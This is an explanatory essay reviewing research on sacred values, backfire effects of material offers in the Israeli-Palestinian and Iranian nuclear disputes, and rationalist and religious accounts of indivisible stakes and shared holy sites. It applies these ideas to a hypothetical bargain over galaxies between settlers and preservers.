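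There is some evidence that people pay to avoid a taboo comparison. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. When an item symbolized love, people chose more expensive, higher-quality versions over cheaper ones that appealed to them equally. They also made less effort to find lower prices and were less willing to negotiate. Even experienced consumers preferred the expensive versions. The amounts are small compared with a million-dollar transplant, but they suggest that people can remain reluctant to compare even when this makes a purchase more expensive. According to Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, sales staff can exploit this reluctance by hinting that a customer who compares the prices of coffins or rings does not really love the person they are for.

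### When people use a sacred value for gain

Open attacks on a sacred value can make its supporters defend it more strongly. Ruttan and Nordgren (2021), in *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, found that self-interested use of the value can have the opposite effect. In the first six of their seven studies (2,785 participants in total), people who saw somebody use a sacred value for self-interested ends came to see that value as less sacred. In two of those six, they were also less willing to donate to related causes. In the seventh, they were less resistant to trading the value away.

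Ruttan and Nordgren suggest two reasons why using a sacred value for gain can weaken observers' commitment to it. Observers may conclude that people normally use the value this way. Such use also provokes less outrage than a taboo tradeoff, so observers do less to defend the value. An offer to buy a galaxy might therefore unite the people who want to preserve it, while a leader who invoked its sacredness to win a larger share of something else might weaken their commitment with little protest.

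This would make it risky for a movement with sincere members to pretend that something is sacred. If the preservers' leaders claimed that every galaxy was sacred and then accepted payment for most of them, their followers might become less attached to the rest. The settlers would also have reason to doubt the next claim. But the studies measured how observers reacted to particular examples, so they do not show whether a committed movement would lose its values over years of bargaining.

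## Material offers and symbolic concessions in real conflicts

Most participants in the laboratory studies had no stake in the tradeoffs they judged. Other researchers asked similar questions of people who might lose their homes or their claim to a homeland. An offer of money made a peace deal less acceptable to those who held the land sacred.

### Settlers, refugees and students

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed three groups in the West Bank and Gaza. They questioned 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. They also questioned 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right to return to land inside Israel, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported the Islamist movement Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

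Each survey contained two experiments on hypothetical peace deals. A third of the participants, chosen at random, read a basic deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with a material sweetener. The rest read it with a symbolic concession, which is an apology, recognition or renunciation that costs the giver something sacred and brings the receiver no material gain. One set of deals for the settlers had these terms:

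| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states, one Jewish and one Palestinian |
| With a sweetener | The same, and the United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

The concession adds little of practical value, because Israel takes in no refugees under the basic deal either. Similarly, in one of the students' deals, Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank, which the basic deal already assigns to a Palestinian state. *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) reports a separate test in which the concessions had no material value for participants.

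All the participants opposed compromise on these issues, but some said they would reject it however great the benefit to their people. These participants, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

The sweetener reduced anger, disgust and support for violent opposition to the deal among the other settlers and students, but increased all three among absolutists. This backfire effect, in which an added benefit makes people more hostile to a deal, appeared among absolutists in all three groups.

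Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. Ginges and colleagues report this effect as a change in the odds of an extreme reaction. The last column below shows what each change would mean if 20 out of 100 people had reacted that way to the basic deal.

| Absolutists | Reaction | Odds multiplied by | Out of 100, instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Intense anger and disgust | 0.518 | 11 |
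| Settlers | Intense support for violence | 0.25 | 6 |
| Refugees | Joy at news of a suicide attack | 0.519 | 11 |

The article gives no comparable figure for the backfire effect, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its strength.

Since the two kinds of participant reacted in opposite ways, the overall effect of a material offer depends on how many of each there are. If the preservers were divided like the settlers, offering money for a galaxy would soften opposition among about half of them and harden it among the rest. That might help win a referendum, but it could provoke a violent minority.

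### How much the experiment can show

Participants were randomly assigned to deals, so comparing absolutists' reactions across deals is fairly reliable. Comparing absolutists with other participants is less reliable, because people's own answers determined their group. Absolutists might, for example, have been more religious or more suspicious of the United States, and either could affect how they reacted to American money. People who have said that no benefit would be great enough may also want to seem consistent when a questionnaire offers them one.

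The experiment recorded what people said about hypothetical deals, and some of its evidence on violence came from participants' predictions of how many of their own people would support it. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) recalls a case closer to a real choice, in which the team showed settlers in Gaza the compensation that Israel's government was then offering them to leave. The settlers fiercely rejected it, and he reports that such offers increased their readiness to use violence against the government.

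Ginges and colleagues relied heavily on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance if there is no real effect. The p-values for the backfire effect among students and settlers would be well below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if doubled. The evidence that symbolic concessions reduced settlers' average support for violence is weaker, with a p-value of around 0.06 even on a one-tailed test.

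The researchers also tested whether concessions worked by convincing people that the other side would keep its word, but concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed. The 2011 review by Ginges and colleagues suggests instead that concessions worked by reducing humiliation, since people felt less humiliated when the other side also gave up something sacred.

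People can become less hostile without agreeing to a deal. Atran notes that an overwhelming majority of people across the political spectrum rejected the basic deals.

### What leaders wanted besides an apology

For *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) put similar proposals to Israeli and Palestinian leaders in February 2007. Fourteen interviewees checked their statements for publication. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding, he refused more sharply: "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an Israeli apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

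Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was open to a Palestinian state if all the major Palestinian factions recognized the Jewish people's right to a state of their own. But he also wanted new textbooks, proof of sincerity, and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. Both men required a symbolic concession before they would bargain over material things, but neither treated it as a substitute for that bargaining.

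The interviews are weaker evidence than the surveys because each leader heard several versions of a deal and could see what the interviewers were comparing. Leaders also have political reasons to sound firm or flexible. The published quotations vary a little too. Netanyahu's answer begins "Yes, but" in the 2007 article and "OK, but" in *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008).

Atran and Axelrod also describe a case in which one side accepted money only after the other acknowledged guilt. Israel was desperately short of money in its early years, but it refused to discuss compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed remorse. In September 1951, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the Jews' immeasurable suffering, though he also claimed that the overwhelming majority of Germans had abhorred the crimes. Atran and Axelrod call his statement half-hearted,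 but it was enough for reconciliation to begin, and reparations followed.

Hamas leaders told Atran of a similar sequence. They indicated that they could keep the right of return as a principle and accept a practical settlement consisting of an apology, the return of a token number of refugees, and *diya*, a customary payment to victims or their heirs. In both cases, people seem to have objected to money as the price of a sacred claim, since the same people could accept it as compensation for a wrong.

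An apology that seems insincere can fail completely. In 2004, the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, apologized to Iraqis whom American soldiers had abused in Abu Ghraib prison, but blamed a few soldiers rather than US policy. According to Atran and Axelrod, large parts of the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed the apology.

Sincere concessions can be very hard to make, because a gesture that calms one side's absolutists may enrage the other's. In one of the 2007 experiments, Israeli recognition that the right of return was historically legitimate was the symbolic concession to refugees. In another, it was the painful compromise that the basic deal demanded of settlers. Pairing two such gestures could help. In one version of the settlers' experiment, Palestinians recognized the Jewish people's historic right in return. Across the settler surveys, absolutists were less angry about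 deals with a Palestinian concession than about the basic deals.

Some concessions may be easier because they give up only a falsehood. In May 2007, Atran and colleagues suggested that Hamas renounce the part of its covenant that cites *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and that Israel renounce an old slogan describing Palestine as a land without people. Leaders on both sides admitted that their own side's claim was false and thought that the other side's renunciation could be a psychological breakthrough. Fighting between Palestinians in Gaza then ended the discussions.

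### The Iranian nuclear studies

The land and holy places in these disputes had been sacred for generations. Iran's nuclear program was a much newer cause, though the government linked it to the struggle to nationalize Iranian oil half a century earlier. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran would give up the program and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. Half read a version in which the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion.

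Participants who said that Iran should never stop the program, however great the benefits, predicted much more public anger when the deal included the money. The difference was 4.65 standard deviations, extraordinarily large for a psychological study. But the true effect is probably much smaller, because only eight people held this view, and in such a small group only a huge difference could reach statistical significance.

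*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger test with 1,418 Iranians, 14% of whom held nuclear energy sacred. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programs. Other versions added either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions if it refused. The effects of the money and the threat did not differ significantly, so the main analysis combined the two.

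Among participants who held nuclear energy sacred, adding money or a threat lowered approval and raised predicted anger. The effect on anger was clearer, and the published statistics imply that it was about 0.4 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate. The effect on approval reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a one-tailed test. Participants without the sacred value responded to neither the money nor the threat, whereas sweeteners had softened the responses of non-absolutists in the 2007 study.

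The effect did not appear when the researchers asked another 579 Iranians about nuclear weapons, although 13% held those sacred too. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that nuclear energy matters more to Iranians' sense of sovereignty and religious duty. They may be right, but only 75 people in this experiment held nuclear weapons sacred, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference in the effect between energy and weapons was also not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that material offers do not always backfire when people call something sacred.

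### Replications and recent work

The 2011 review by Ginges and colleagues lists other studies that found the backfire effect among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, Muslims in India asked about Kashmir, and Hindus asked about the site of the Babri Mosque. The effect is therefore not limited to one conflict. But members of the same research network carried out these studies, which may share choices about wording and analysis.

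The review also describes an experiment on compensation for the families of Palestinian suicide attackers. Palestinians found the compensation less acceptable as the sum rose from 10,000 to 100,000 to 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. The same pattern appeared among people who thought the attacks were unacceptable, so some of the aversion to large payments may be unrelated to holding the attackers' cause sacred.

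*Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a study of Israelis, found that information about losses influenced people more than information about gains. For non-religious Israelis, a concrete future threat to democracy could change attitudes to the conflict. Telling people what they will lose from a conflict might avoid the insult of offering to pay them.

Atran's more recent work is mainly about willingness to fight. A survey of 500 people in Gaza in January 2025, after 15 months of war, found that roughly a fifth both held Islamic law sacred and felt completely united with Palestine. This group was the most willing to make sacrifices, including fighting and dying. The result adds little direct evidence about the backfire effect because it concerns devotion to a cause rather than reactions to improved offers.

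Atran uses this work to argue against Stephen Walt, a political scientist who thinks negotiators should set moral disputes aside and bargain over territory, resources and power. Atran would address the sacred issues directly, through recognition and apology. The 2007 experiments show that money is a bad way to get absolutists to compromise on a sacred issue. But they cannot settle the disagreement with Walt, because they didn't test a deal that left the sacred issue alone.

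### How preferences become sacred

If nuclear energy could become sacred within a few decades, so could other recent causes. In *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012) proposed that religious rituals can make an ordinary thing sacred, as when a ceremony turns water into holy water, and that groups do this more when they feel threatened.

They first asked 334 Americans whether they would change their position on various issues for any amount of money. Refusals were slightly more common among people who prayed and attended services more often (a correlation of 0.10). The average participant refused on 22 of 31 issues, and the full list included preferring a Mac to a PC. Refusing a hypothetical payment may therefore be too easy a test of sacredness. But an earlier study found that such refusals strongly predicted whether people would sell their stated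 position for real money.

In a second study, 56 New Yorkers answered questions about their religious practice either before or after they considered 20 issues. Those who answered the religious questions first treated an average of 15.9 issues as sacred, compared with 13.5 for the others. This is experimental evidence that a reminder of religion can increase the number of sacred claims people make, but the sample was small and the test was one-tailed.

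The third study followed 600 young Palestinians. The researchers measured religious practice and feelings of threat between 2006 and 2008, and sacred values in 2011. By then, between 84% and 90% of participants held each of three political positions sacred: sovereignty over East Jerusalem, the right of return, and refusal to recognize Israel. Religious practice and feelings of threat together predicted who held the first two sacred, but not the third. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not establish a cause.

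Threat may also change how people judge violence. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, links their support for violence more closely to a sense of justice and meaning than to its practical benefits. Exclusion may have a similar effect to threat. Atran describes research in which people who felt socially excluded began to treat important but previously non-sacred values as sacred.

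These findings suggest that people who now have only a mild preference for untouched galaxies might come to hold them sacred if a powerful rival shut them out of decisions about space and they built ceremonies and a shared identity around their resistance. Much less is known about how preferences lose their sacredness. Sheikh and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody yet knew how this happens.

### When a future agent would react this way

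An agent can hold something sacred without showing the backfire effect. Suppose an artificial agent gives a galaxy lexical priority, so that no ordinary benefit can outweigh its loss. A deal that destroys the galaxy scores (−1, 0), and the same deal with a payment worth 100 scores (−1, 100). Refusal scores (0, 0), so the agent rejects both deals. It still prefers the deal with the payment to the one without, so offering the payment doesn't change its decision or make it more hostile.

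The payment would backfire only if it made the deal worse by the agent's own standards. This could happen if the agent considered selling the galaxy a further wrong, beyond losing it. The paid deal might then score (−2, 100). Designers could build in such a rule, or an agent could learn it from people, but consistent choice doesn't require it.

An agent could also react badly because of what it inferred from the offer. A very large payment might suggest that the deal had a hidden drawback, or that the settlers would pay even more. This doesn't seem to explain the human results, since the effect remained in both Iranian studies after the researchers allowed for suspicion that the deal was misleading. But an artificial bargainer could draw such inferences without feeling insulted, in which case the settlers could respond by disclosing more about the deal, but an apology would not help.

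The effect could also come from the people an agent represents, if they would punish it for considering an offer of money. The settlers would then face the human reaction even though the agent had no sense of honor.

A symbolic concession would also have to appeal to something the agent values. An agent that cared only about the fate of galaxies would value an apology only as evidence of what the settlers would do next. Words alone might be poor evidence, but a renunciation that made future expansion harder could matter a great deal to it. Human absolutists seem to value recognition for its own sake, often because of a past wrong. Preservers whom the settlers had never harmed would have less reason to want an apology, though they might still want the settlers to acknowledge that leaving a galaxy untouched is a legitimate aim.

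## What makes a stake indivisible

People use the word "indivisible" for at least three situations: nobody can divide the object, dividing it would leave pieces worth little, or no deal, even one that keeps the object whole, is better for every party than fighting. The parties have nothing to bargain about only in the third situation. Even when an object can't be divided or would be worth little in pieces, some deal can still be much better for every party than fighting.

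### Solomon's baby

*Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (Toft 2001) uses the biblical story of King Solomon to show that people can literally divide a thing without dividing it in any meaningful way. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon threatens to cut it in half, though neither half would be a child. One woman gives up her claim to save the baby's life, which convinces him that she is the mother.

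Even so, the women had deals available. *Dividing the Indivisible* (Young 1994) lists eight ways to settle rival claims to a single object: cut it, toss a coin for it, take turns, own it jointly, give it away, sell it and split the money, compensate whoever goes without, or let the strongest claim win. Cutting and selling are monstrous when the object is a child, but divorced parents often take turns, and courts often give custody to the fitter parent. In the story, the mother preferred losing her son to seeing him killed. If her rival also wanted him alive, both women could have preferred a deal that spared him to Solomon's.

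A throne can't be physically divided, but a share of it could still be worth a good deal if the claimants reigned in alternate years. Galaxies are easy to divide physically, but a share of them is useless to preservers who want no settlement anywhere.

### Payments, linked issues and taking turns

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight when they could avoid the costs of war by agreeing in advance to its likely result. Indivisibility is one possible answer. In the earlier example, fighting is worth 0.3 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives the settlers between 0.3 and 0.7. If the whole prize must go to one side, the settlers' share is either 1 or 0, both outside that range, and the side that gets nothing would rather fight.

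This requires the losses from fighting to be fairly small. If each side lost 0.6 by fighting, an even chance of victory would be worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the side without the prize would do better not to fight.

Fearon finds the explanation logically sound but rarely convincing, because states have several ways to create outcomes between 1 and 0. One side can take the whole prize and pay the other. If the settlers took every galaxy and gave the preservers something that each side values at 0.4, the settlers would keep 0.6 and the preservers would have 0.4, and both would do better than by fighting. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also link the dispute to another one, with each side giving way on one of them. They can alternate possession or decide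 it by chance. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

When states fail to do any of this, Fearon looks for the cause in domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War began with a quarrel over who would become king of Spain. Alternating kings would have solved the problem in principle, but it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work. Similarly, seventeenth-century princes traded provinces much more freely than leaders could after the rise of nationalism.

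University teaching differs somewhat on how much weight to give indivisibility as a cause of war. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility* treats it as a cause in theory but not in practice, while MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, slides from a 2023 course, lists it with uncertainty and shifting power as one of three rational causes.

Fearon's remedies depend on the other side valuing what it receives. In the West Bank and Gaza surveys, adding a payment made a deal more offensive to absolutists, so a payment meant to bring the deal into the bargaining range could have moved it further outside.

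### Homelands and precedents

Toft has a different objection to the appeal to side payments. Even if payments can always make an issue divisible, she argues, that does not explain why some parties accept them and others do not. She lists Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens as peoples who rejected such offers.

Toft argues that ethnic groups and states both link territory to survival, but in different ways. A group may see its homeland as part of its identity, because control of the land protects its language, culture and religion. A state with many minorities fears that letting one region go will set a precedent. If it has six equally valuable regions and believes that one departure would give each of the other five a 50% chance of leaving too, it would lose 3.5 regions on average by letting the first one go. Compensation for one region would be far too little.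 This is why, on Toft's account, states will fight for land that is worthless or even costs them more than it brings in.

Toft expects war when a group demands independence and the state sees the land as indivisible, and a settlement if either condition is missing. Between 1991 and 1994 Moscow worried about precedent in both Chechnya and Tatarstan, but only Chechnya demanded full independence, and only that dispute ended in war. She attributes the difference to the Chechens being concentrated in their region while the Tatars were dispersed. The comparison fits her theory, but the republics differed in many other ways, and two cases cannot rule those out as explanations.

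Fearon and Toft both place the obstacle in people's politics and beliefs, not in the land. Fearon concludes that the issue was therefore divisible. Toft thinks this makes little difference to a negotiator, because a government that cannot survive partitioning a homeland is as constrained as one that faces a physical barrier. Toft seems right about any particular round of talks. Over a longer period, the difference between political and physical obstacles matters, since beliefs can change and a well-chosen argument can sometimes get around them. Toft suggests that Mikhail Gorbachev could have let the Baltic republics leave the Soviet Union on the grounds that it had annexed them by force, a claim that no other Soviet republic with a right to secede could make.

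Stacie Goddard argues that whether land comes to seem indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain, and Ron Hassner argues that disputed territory looks increasingly indivisible the longer the quarrel lasts. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on cognitive and evolutionary studies of religion to take a more optimistic view of conflicts over sacred land than is usual. If these accounts are right, the preservers' choice of argument could matter as much as their feelings. For example, a movement that defends one galaxy for its special history can give up others, whereas a movement that says nobody may ever settle any galaxy would contradict its own case by conceding even one.

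### The loser of the coin toss

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further than Fearon. Even if nobody can divide the prize or will accept compensation for it, there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war. War over an indivisible prize is already a kind of lottery, in which one side wins everything, the other gets nothing, and both suffer losses from fighting. Both sides would do better to agree to a lottery with the same odds, because they would avoid those losses.

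If the odds are even and each side loses 0.2 by fighting, war is worth 0.3 to each, as before, while a fair coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5. (In Powell's own formula, fighting destroys a fraction of the prize, so only the winner bears the loss. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, still less than the coin toss.) If one side were stronger, a weighted lottery could give it the same chance of winning as war would. The argument also covers parties who like to gamble, because the lottery offers them the same gamble without the losses from fighting.

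The trouble begins when the coin lands. The loser now has 0, and could have 0.3 by going to war after all. The winner knows this before the toss, and so does everyone else:

| What the loser does | Winner of the toss gets | Loser of the toss gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the result | 1 | 0 |
| Fights anyway | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the loser of a coin toss will ignore the result and go to war, the toss is worth no more to the parties than the war. Powell therefore argues that the parties fail to settle because they cannot bind themselves to a deal they would both like, and he concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. He compares the toss to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

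The example also shows that an even split of a divisible stake can hold without an enforcer. Each side has 0.5 and would have to risk it in a war worth 0.3, so neither wants to attack. Side payments are more like the toss, because the side that is paid may still gain by fighting. If the preservers took their 0.4 in advance and then fought for the galaxies, they would expect 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, provided the war did not put the payment at risk. The settlers would be wiser to pay in instalments that stopped if fighting began.

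The loser of a toss may accept the result in several circumstances. An outside power could deter the loser from fighting with a punishment that outweighed the 0.3 the loser expects to gain by it. The winner's possession of the prize might also be enough to deter a war. If it made the winner so strong that the loser's chance of victory fell from 50% to below 20%, the expected gain from war would no longer cover the 0.2 lost by fighting. The prospect of further tosses could help too, which may be why lotteries suit people who divide up contracts year after year. A family that honors a lost draw gives up 0.3 now, but gains 0.2 on each later contract that is settled by lot instead of by fighting. If breaking one result would end the lotteries for good, honoring it is worthwhile so long as there is always at least a 60% chance of another contract. A single toss for the whole reachable universe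 would lack this incentive, because no further tosses would follow.

The same kind of failure can occur over a stake that can be divided perfectly. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, study wars in which one side fights mainly to keep what it holds for as long as the fighting lasts, as the Tamil Tigers did in Sri Lanka for a quarter of a century. Suppose a weak and very impatient party would hold all of a territory during a long war that reduced its payoff by 0.1 a year. It would want at least 0.9 of the territory in any permanent split. A very patient opponent with an 80% chance of eventual victory would want about 0.8. These demands add up to 1.7 times the territory, so no permanent split would satisfy both. Both would gain if the weak party kept the territory for as long as the war would have lasted and the two sides then divided it according to their chances of victory. But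 the weak party would refuse to hand anything over when the time came.

Powell's argument also assumes that the parties agree about the odds. If each side believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would value war at 0.6, and no lottery could give both a 60% chance. Fearon points out that fully rational parties should disagree this way only if they have different information. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so talking may not resolve the disagreement.

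Some future agents might escape the commitment problem if they could make the unbreakable contracts that Forethought imagines. The loser of a coin toss would then be unable to back out, so an indivisible object would no longer be a reason for war between agents who cared only about results. Human states have never had such contracts, so their history does not show that these contracts are possible.

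### Drawing lots for something sacred

People dislike deciding serious matters by chance, even when they see equally good reasons for each option. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) told 119 Dutch students about two people injured in a car crash, a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who had caused it. The hospital had only one intensive care place. Among students asked to judge the arguments for saving each patient, 59% said they were equally strong, but only 17% of those asked to choose what to do would toss a coin. In a second experiment, 76% called the two claims equal, yet only 36% picked the coin as the fairest way to choose.

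Surveys on less dramatic questions also show resistance to deciding by lottery. Keren and Teigen cite a Swiss survey in which 26% of respondents found a lottery acceptable for siting nuclear waste, and Young reports that 62% of an Austrian sample thought one inappropriate for siting a toxic waste facility. American judges have been officially rebuked for deciding disputes by coin toss, including one over where two girls would spend Christmas.

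Young attributes the rarity of high-stakes lotteries to risk aversion. That could explain why people prefer a division or compensation to a lottery, but not why they would prefer a war, which is also a gamble and a more expensive one. The surveys don't settle this either, because respondents compared a lottery with expert judgment, negotiation or a doctor's decision, but never with fighting.

Elster (1987) offers a different explanation in *Taming Chance*. He argues that people are reluctant to admit when reasons can't settle a choice, and prefer "the rituals of reason" to choosing at random. Holders of a sacred value may feel this reluctance more strongly, since they usually think their reasons are decisive. A fair coin toss gives their claim and their opponent's claim equal standing. Someone who believes that a shrine belongs to their people by right could find that equality insulting,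 even if the toss gave them better odds than a war would.

Still, drawing lots is not a taboo tradeoff, because nobody exchanges the sacred thing for an ordinary good. Each side risks losing it for a chance to secure it, which is closer to a tragic tradeoff. Keren and Teigen's scenarios did not involve holy objects, so we can only guess how believers would react to a lottery for one.

Religion can also count in favor of drawing lots. In the Book of Numbers, God commands the Israelites to divide their land by lot. The English clergyman Thomas Gataker, in his 1619 book on lots, argued against the belief that they reveal God's particular will. One of his arguments was that people often settle a matter by a past event whose result they don't yet know, and even God cannot change the past. Elster replies that God could still influence which result the parties attach to which outcome. If both communities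 believed that lots reveal God's will, a draw might be the most respectful procedure available. If only one did, the other would see the draw as mere chance, and a devout loser could always decide that the result did not reveal God's will.

Even small prizes can cause resentment. Young recounts that when India and Pakistan separated in 1947, an aide to the viceroy tossed a coin to divide twelve ceremonial carriages, and India won the six trimmed with gold. One coachman's horn was left over. The Pakistani representative was already fuming, so the aide did not risk a second toss and kept the horn himself.

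Artificial agents might not share the dislike of chance. An agent that ranked options only by their likely results would prefer a fair coin toss to a war with the same odds, but one with a rule against ever staking the galaxy would refuse. An agent that represented people might also have to refuse if they thought the procedure an insult. Capable agents would also need to worry more about cheating. Elster retells the story of Darius, who agreed with his rivals that the empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first, then made his own horse neigh by leading it to expect a mare. To prevent such cheating, Elster suggests that one party name a past event whose result neither knows, and that the other decide which result favors whom. This works only if neither party can secretly work out the result, which is harder to guarantee when one is much more intelligent.

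### When one side counts loss as unboundedly bad

Suppose the settlers still value victory at 1, the preservers value it at V, and each side would lose a fixed 0.2 in lives or money by fighting. As Fearon notes, these losses matter only relative to what a party hopes to win. The preservers value war at 0.5V − 0.2, so they will accept any lottery that gives the settlers a chance below 0.5 + 0.2/V.

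| Value of winning to the preservers (V) | Settlers' chance in a lottery that both prefer to war | Penalty needed to stop the preservers fighting after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% to 70% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 30% to 52% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 30% to 50.02% | 499.8 |

However large V becomes, the range never falls below half its original width, because the settlers still want to avoid losses from fighting, even though the preservers stop making concessions to avoid their own. If both sides valued victory without limit, the range would shrink towards a single point, a lottery with the same odds as the war. Since nobody knows those odds exactly, each side could easily believe it would do slightly better by fighting.

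This result depends on the cost being fixed. If war damages the prize, as in Powell's formula, the loss grows with the prize's value. When fighting destroys a fifth of whatever the winner gets, both sides prefer any lottery that gives the settlers between a 40% and 60% chance of winning to war, whether V is 1 or a trillion. Parties who hold the same thing sacred therefore have a strong reason to avoid a war that could ruin it, even if they care nothing for money or their own lives.

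Preservers who gave the galaxy lexical priority over ordinary goods would also accept a fair toss. The toss and a war with even odds both score −0.5 on the sacred scale, but the toss scores higher on the ordinary scale because it avoids the losses of fighting. Preservers who gave the galaxy's loss a value of minus infinity would have no preference between the two.

Enforcement is much harder. The last column of the table grows with V, and no ordinary penalty would deter lexical preservers who had lost a toss but still had some chance of saving the galaxy. The only reliable safeguard would be to remove that chance. Settling the galaxy might do so quickly, because fighting cannot make it untouched again once people have built on it. But if the preservers won the toss, the galaxy would remain available for settlement, and they would need protection against the settlers for as long as anyone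 wanted to settle it.

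## Holy sites that were fought over, divided or shared

Rulers and courts have partitioned shrines, made worshippers take turns, put rival clergy in joint charge and offered the losing side land elsewhere. The political scientists Ron Hassner and Stacie Goddard disagree about why these remedies so often fail. Hassner blames what believers take a holy place to be, while Goddard blames the arguments leaders use to claim it. The anthropologist Richard Sosis agrees with Hassner about shrines but thinks holy lands are much easier to divide.

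### Why a shrine resists division

In a 2003 article, *To Halve and to Hold*, Hassner set out three conditions for a place to be indivisible. It must have integrity, meaning that splitting it would reduce its value. The parties must mean the same place when they argue about it, which is the boundary condition. The place must also be nonfungible, meaning that nobody can replace it or exchange it for something of equal value. Kono (2017) restates these conditions in *Sacred Space Conflicts* before attacking Hassner's conclusions.

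Each condition rules out one way of settling the dispute. Integrity rules out giving half to each side. If the parties agree on the boundaries, they cannot settle by finding that they want different plots. If the place is nonfungible, the loser will not accept a substitute. Hassner means all three conditions to describe beliefs. A wall can physically divide any temple, but the division fails if worshippers think that neither half is still the temple. He adds that indivisibility causes trouble only when more than one party feels it needs to own the place.

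In *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2009) explains where these beliefs come from. Following Mircea Eliade, a scholar of religion, he lists three things believers find at a holy place: a way to communicate with the divine, a lasting divine presence, and a layout that reflects the order of the universe. Many believers regard such a place as the center of the world, which the ancient Greeks marked with a carved "navel" stone at Delphi. Orthodox Christians recognize a similar stone in Jerusalem's Church of the Holy Sepulchre. A replica elsewhere can remind people of the original, as synagogues recall the Temple in Jerusalem, but nobody believes that what happened at the original site also happened there.

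Believers do substitute one holy site for another over longer periods. Ben Ami Naama's review of *War on Sacred Grounds* describes Hassner's example of Christians turning to Rome after the Muslim conquest made Jerusalem unsafe for pilgrims. Hassner thinks a charismatic leader who knows the religious law can sometimes establish a new center. A site that is nonfungible to believers now may therefore not be to their successors.

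### Centrality and vulnerability

To predict which sites people would fight over, Hassner proposed two measures of a site's importance. Centrality is how strongly a group believes that the site provides the three things on Eliade's list, compared with its other sites. Vulnerability, which the 2003 article called exclusivity, is how far the group restricts, watches and punishes what people do there. Hassner expects a group to defend a central site more readily, and to take offence more easily at outsiders in a vulnerable one.

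Some religions rank their own sites numerically. A tradition attributed to Muhammad makes one prayer worth 1,000 in Jerusalem, 10,000 in Medina and 100,000 in Mecca. For medieval Christians, a pilgrimage to Rome earned twice the merit of one to St David's in Wales. These figures compare acts of worship, not ownership, so they don't imply that Muslims would accept many lesser sites in exchange for Mecca.

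Neither a site's importance to believers nor the strictness of its rules is enough on its own to make conflict likely. Members of four religions revere Mount Kailash in Tibet, but they have few occasions to clash there because hardly anybody goes to its peak. St Peter's in Rome is central to Catholics, but tourists of every faith may enter. A small convent may matter to few people and still have rules that visitors easily break. More important sites usually have stricter rules, as in Mecca and Medina, where Saudi Arabia bans non-Muslims from coming within 15 miles.

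An observer can check a site's rank and its rules before any violence starts, which makes Hassner's theory easier to test than a bare claim that shrines are indivisible. The effect of a strict rule is harder to predict, because it can provoke a fight if outsiders break it but can also prevent one by keeping a group's own members out of a disputed place.

### Claims that leave no room for a rival

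Goddard (2006) argues in *Uncommon Ground* that political leaders choose how to justify a claim to territory in order to gain an advantage, but that their choice has unintended effects. Some justifications appeal to people on both sides and let each side accept that the other has a legitimate claim. Others win over one coalition by denying that its opponents have any claim. Leaders who rely on the second kind can become unable to recognize their opponents' demands. By the time they negotiate, the claims are incompatible and the territory seems indivisible.

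Goddard (2010) offers this as an alternative to two existing explanations. Rational bargaining theories, such as Fearon's, reduce indivisibility to other bargaining problems, but it can be socially real. Identity-based theories treat it as an automatic result of religious or ethnic attachment, although politicians can use the same identity for different purposes.

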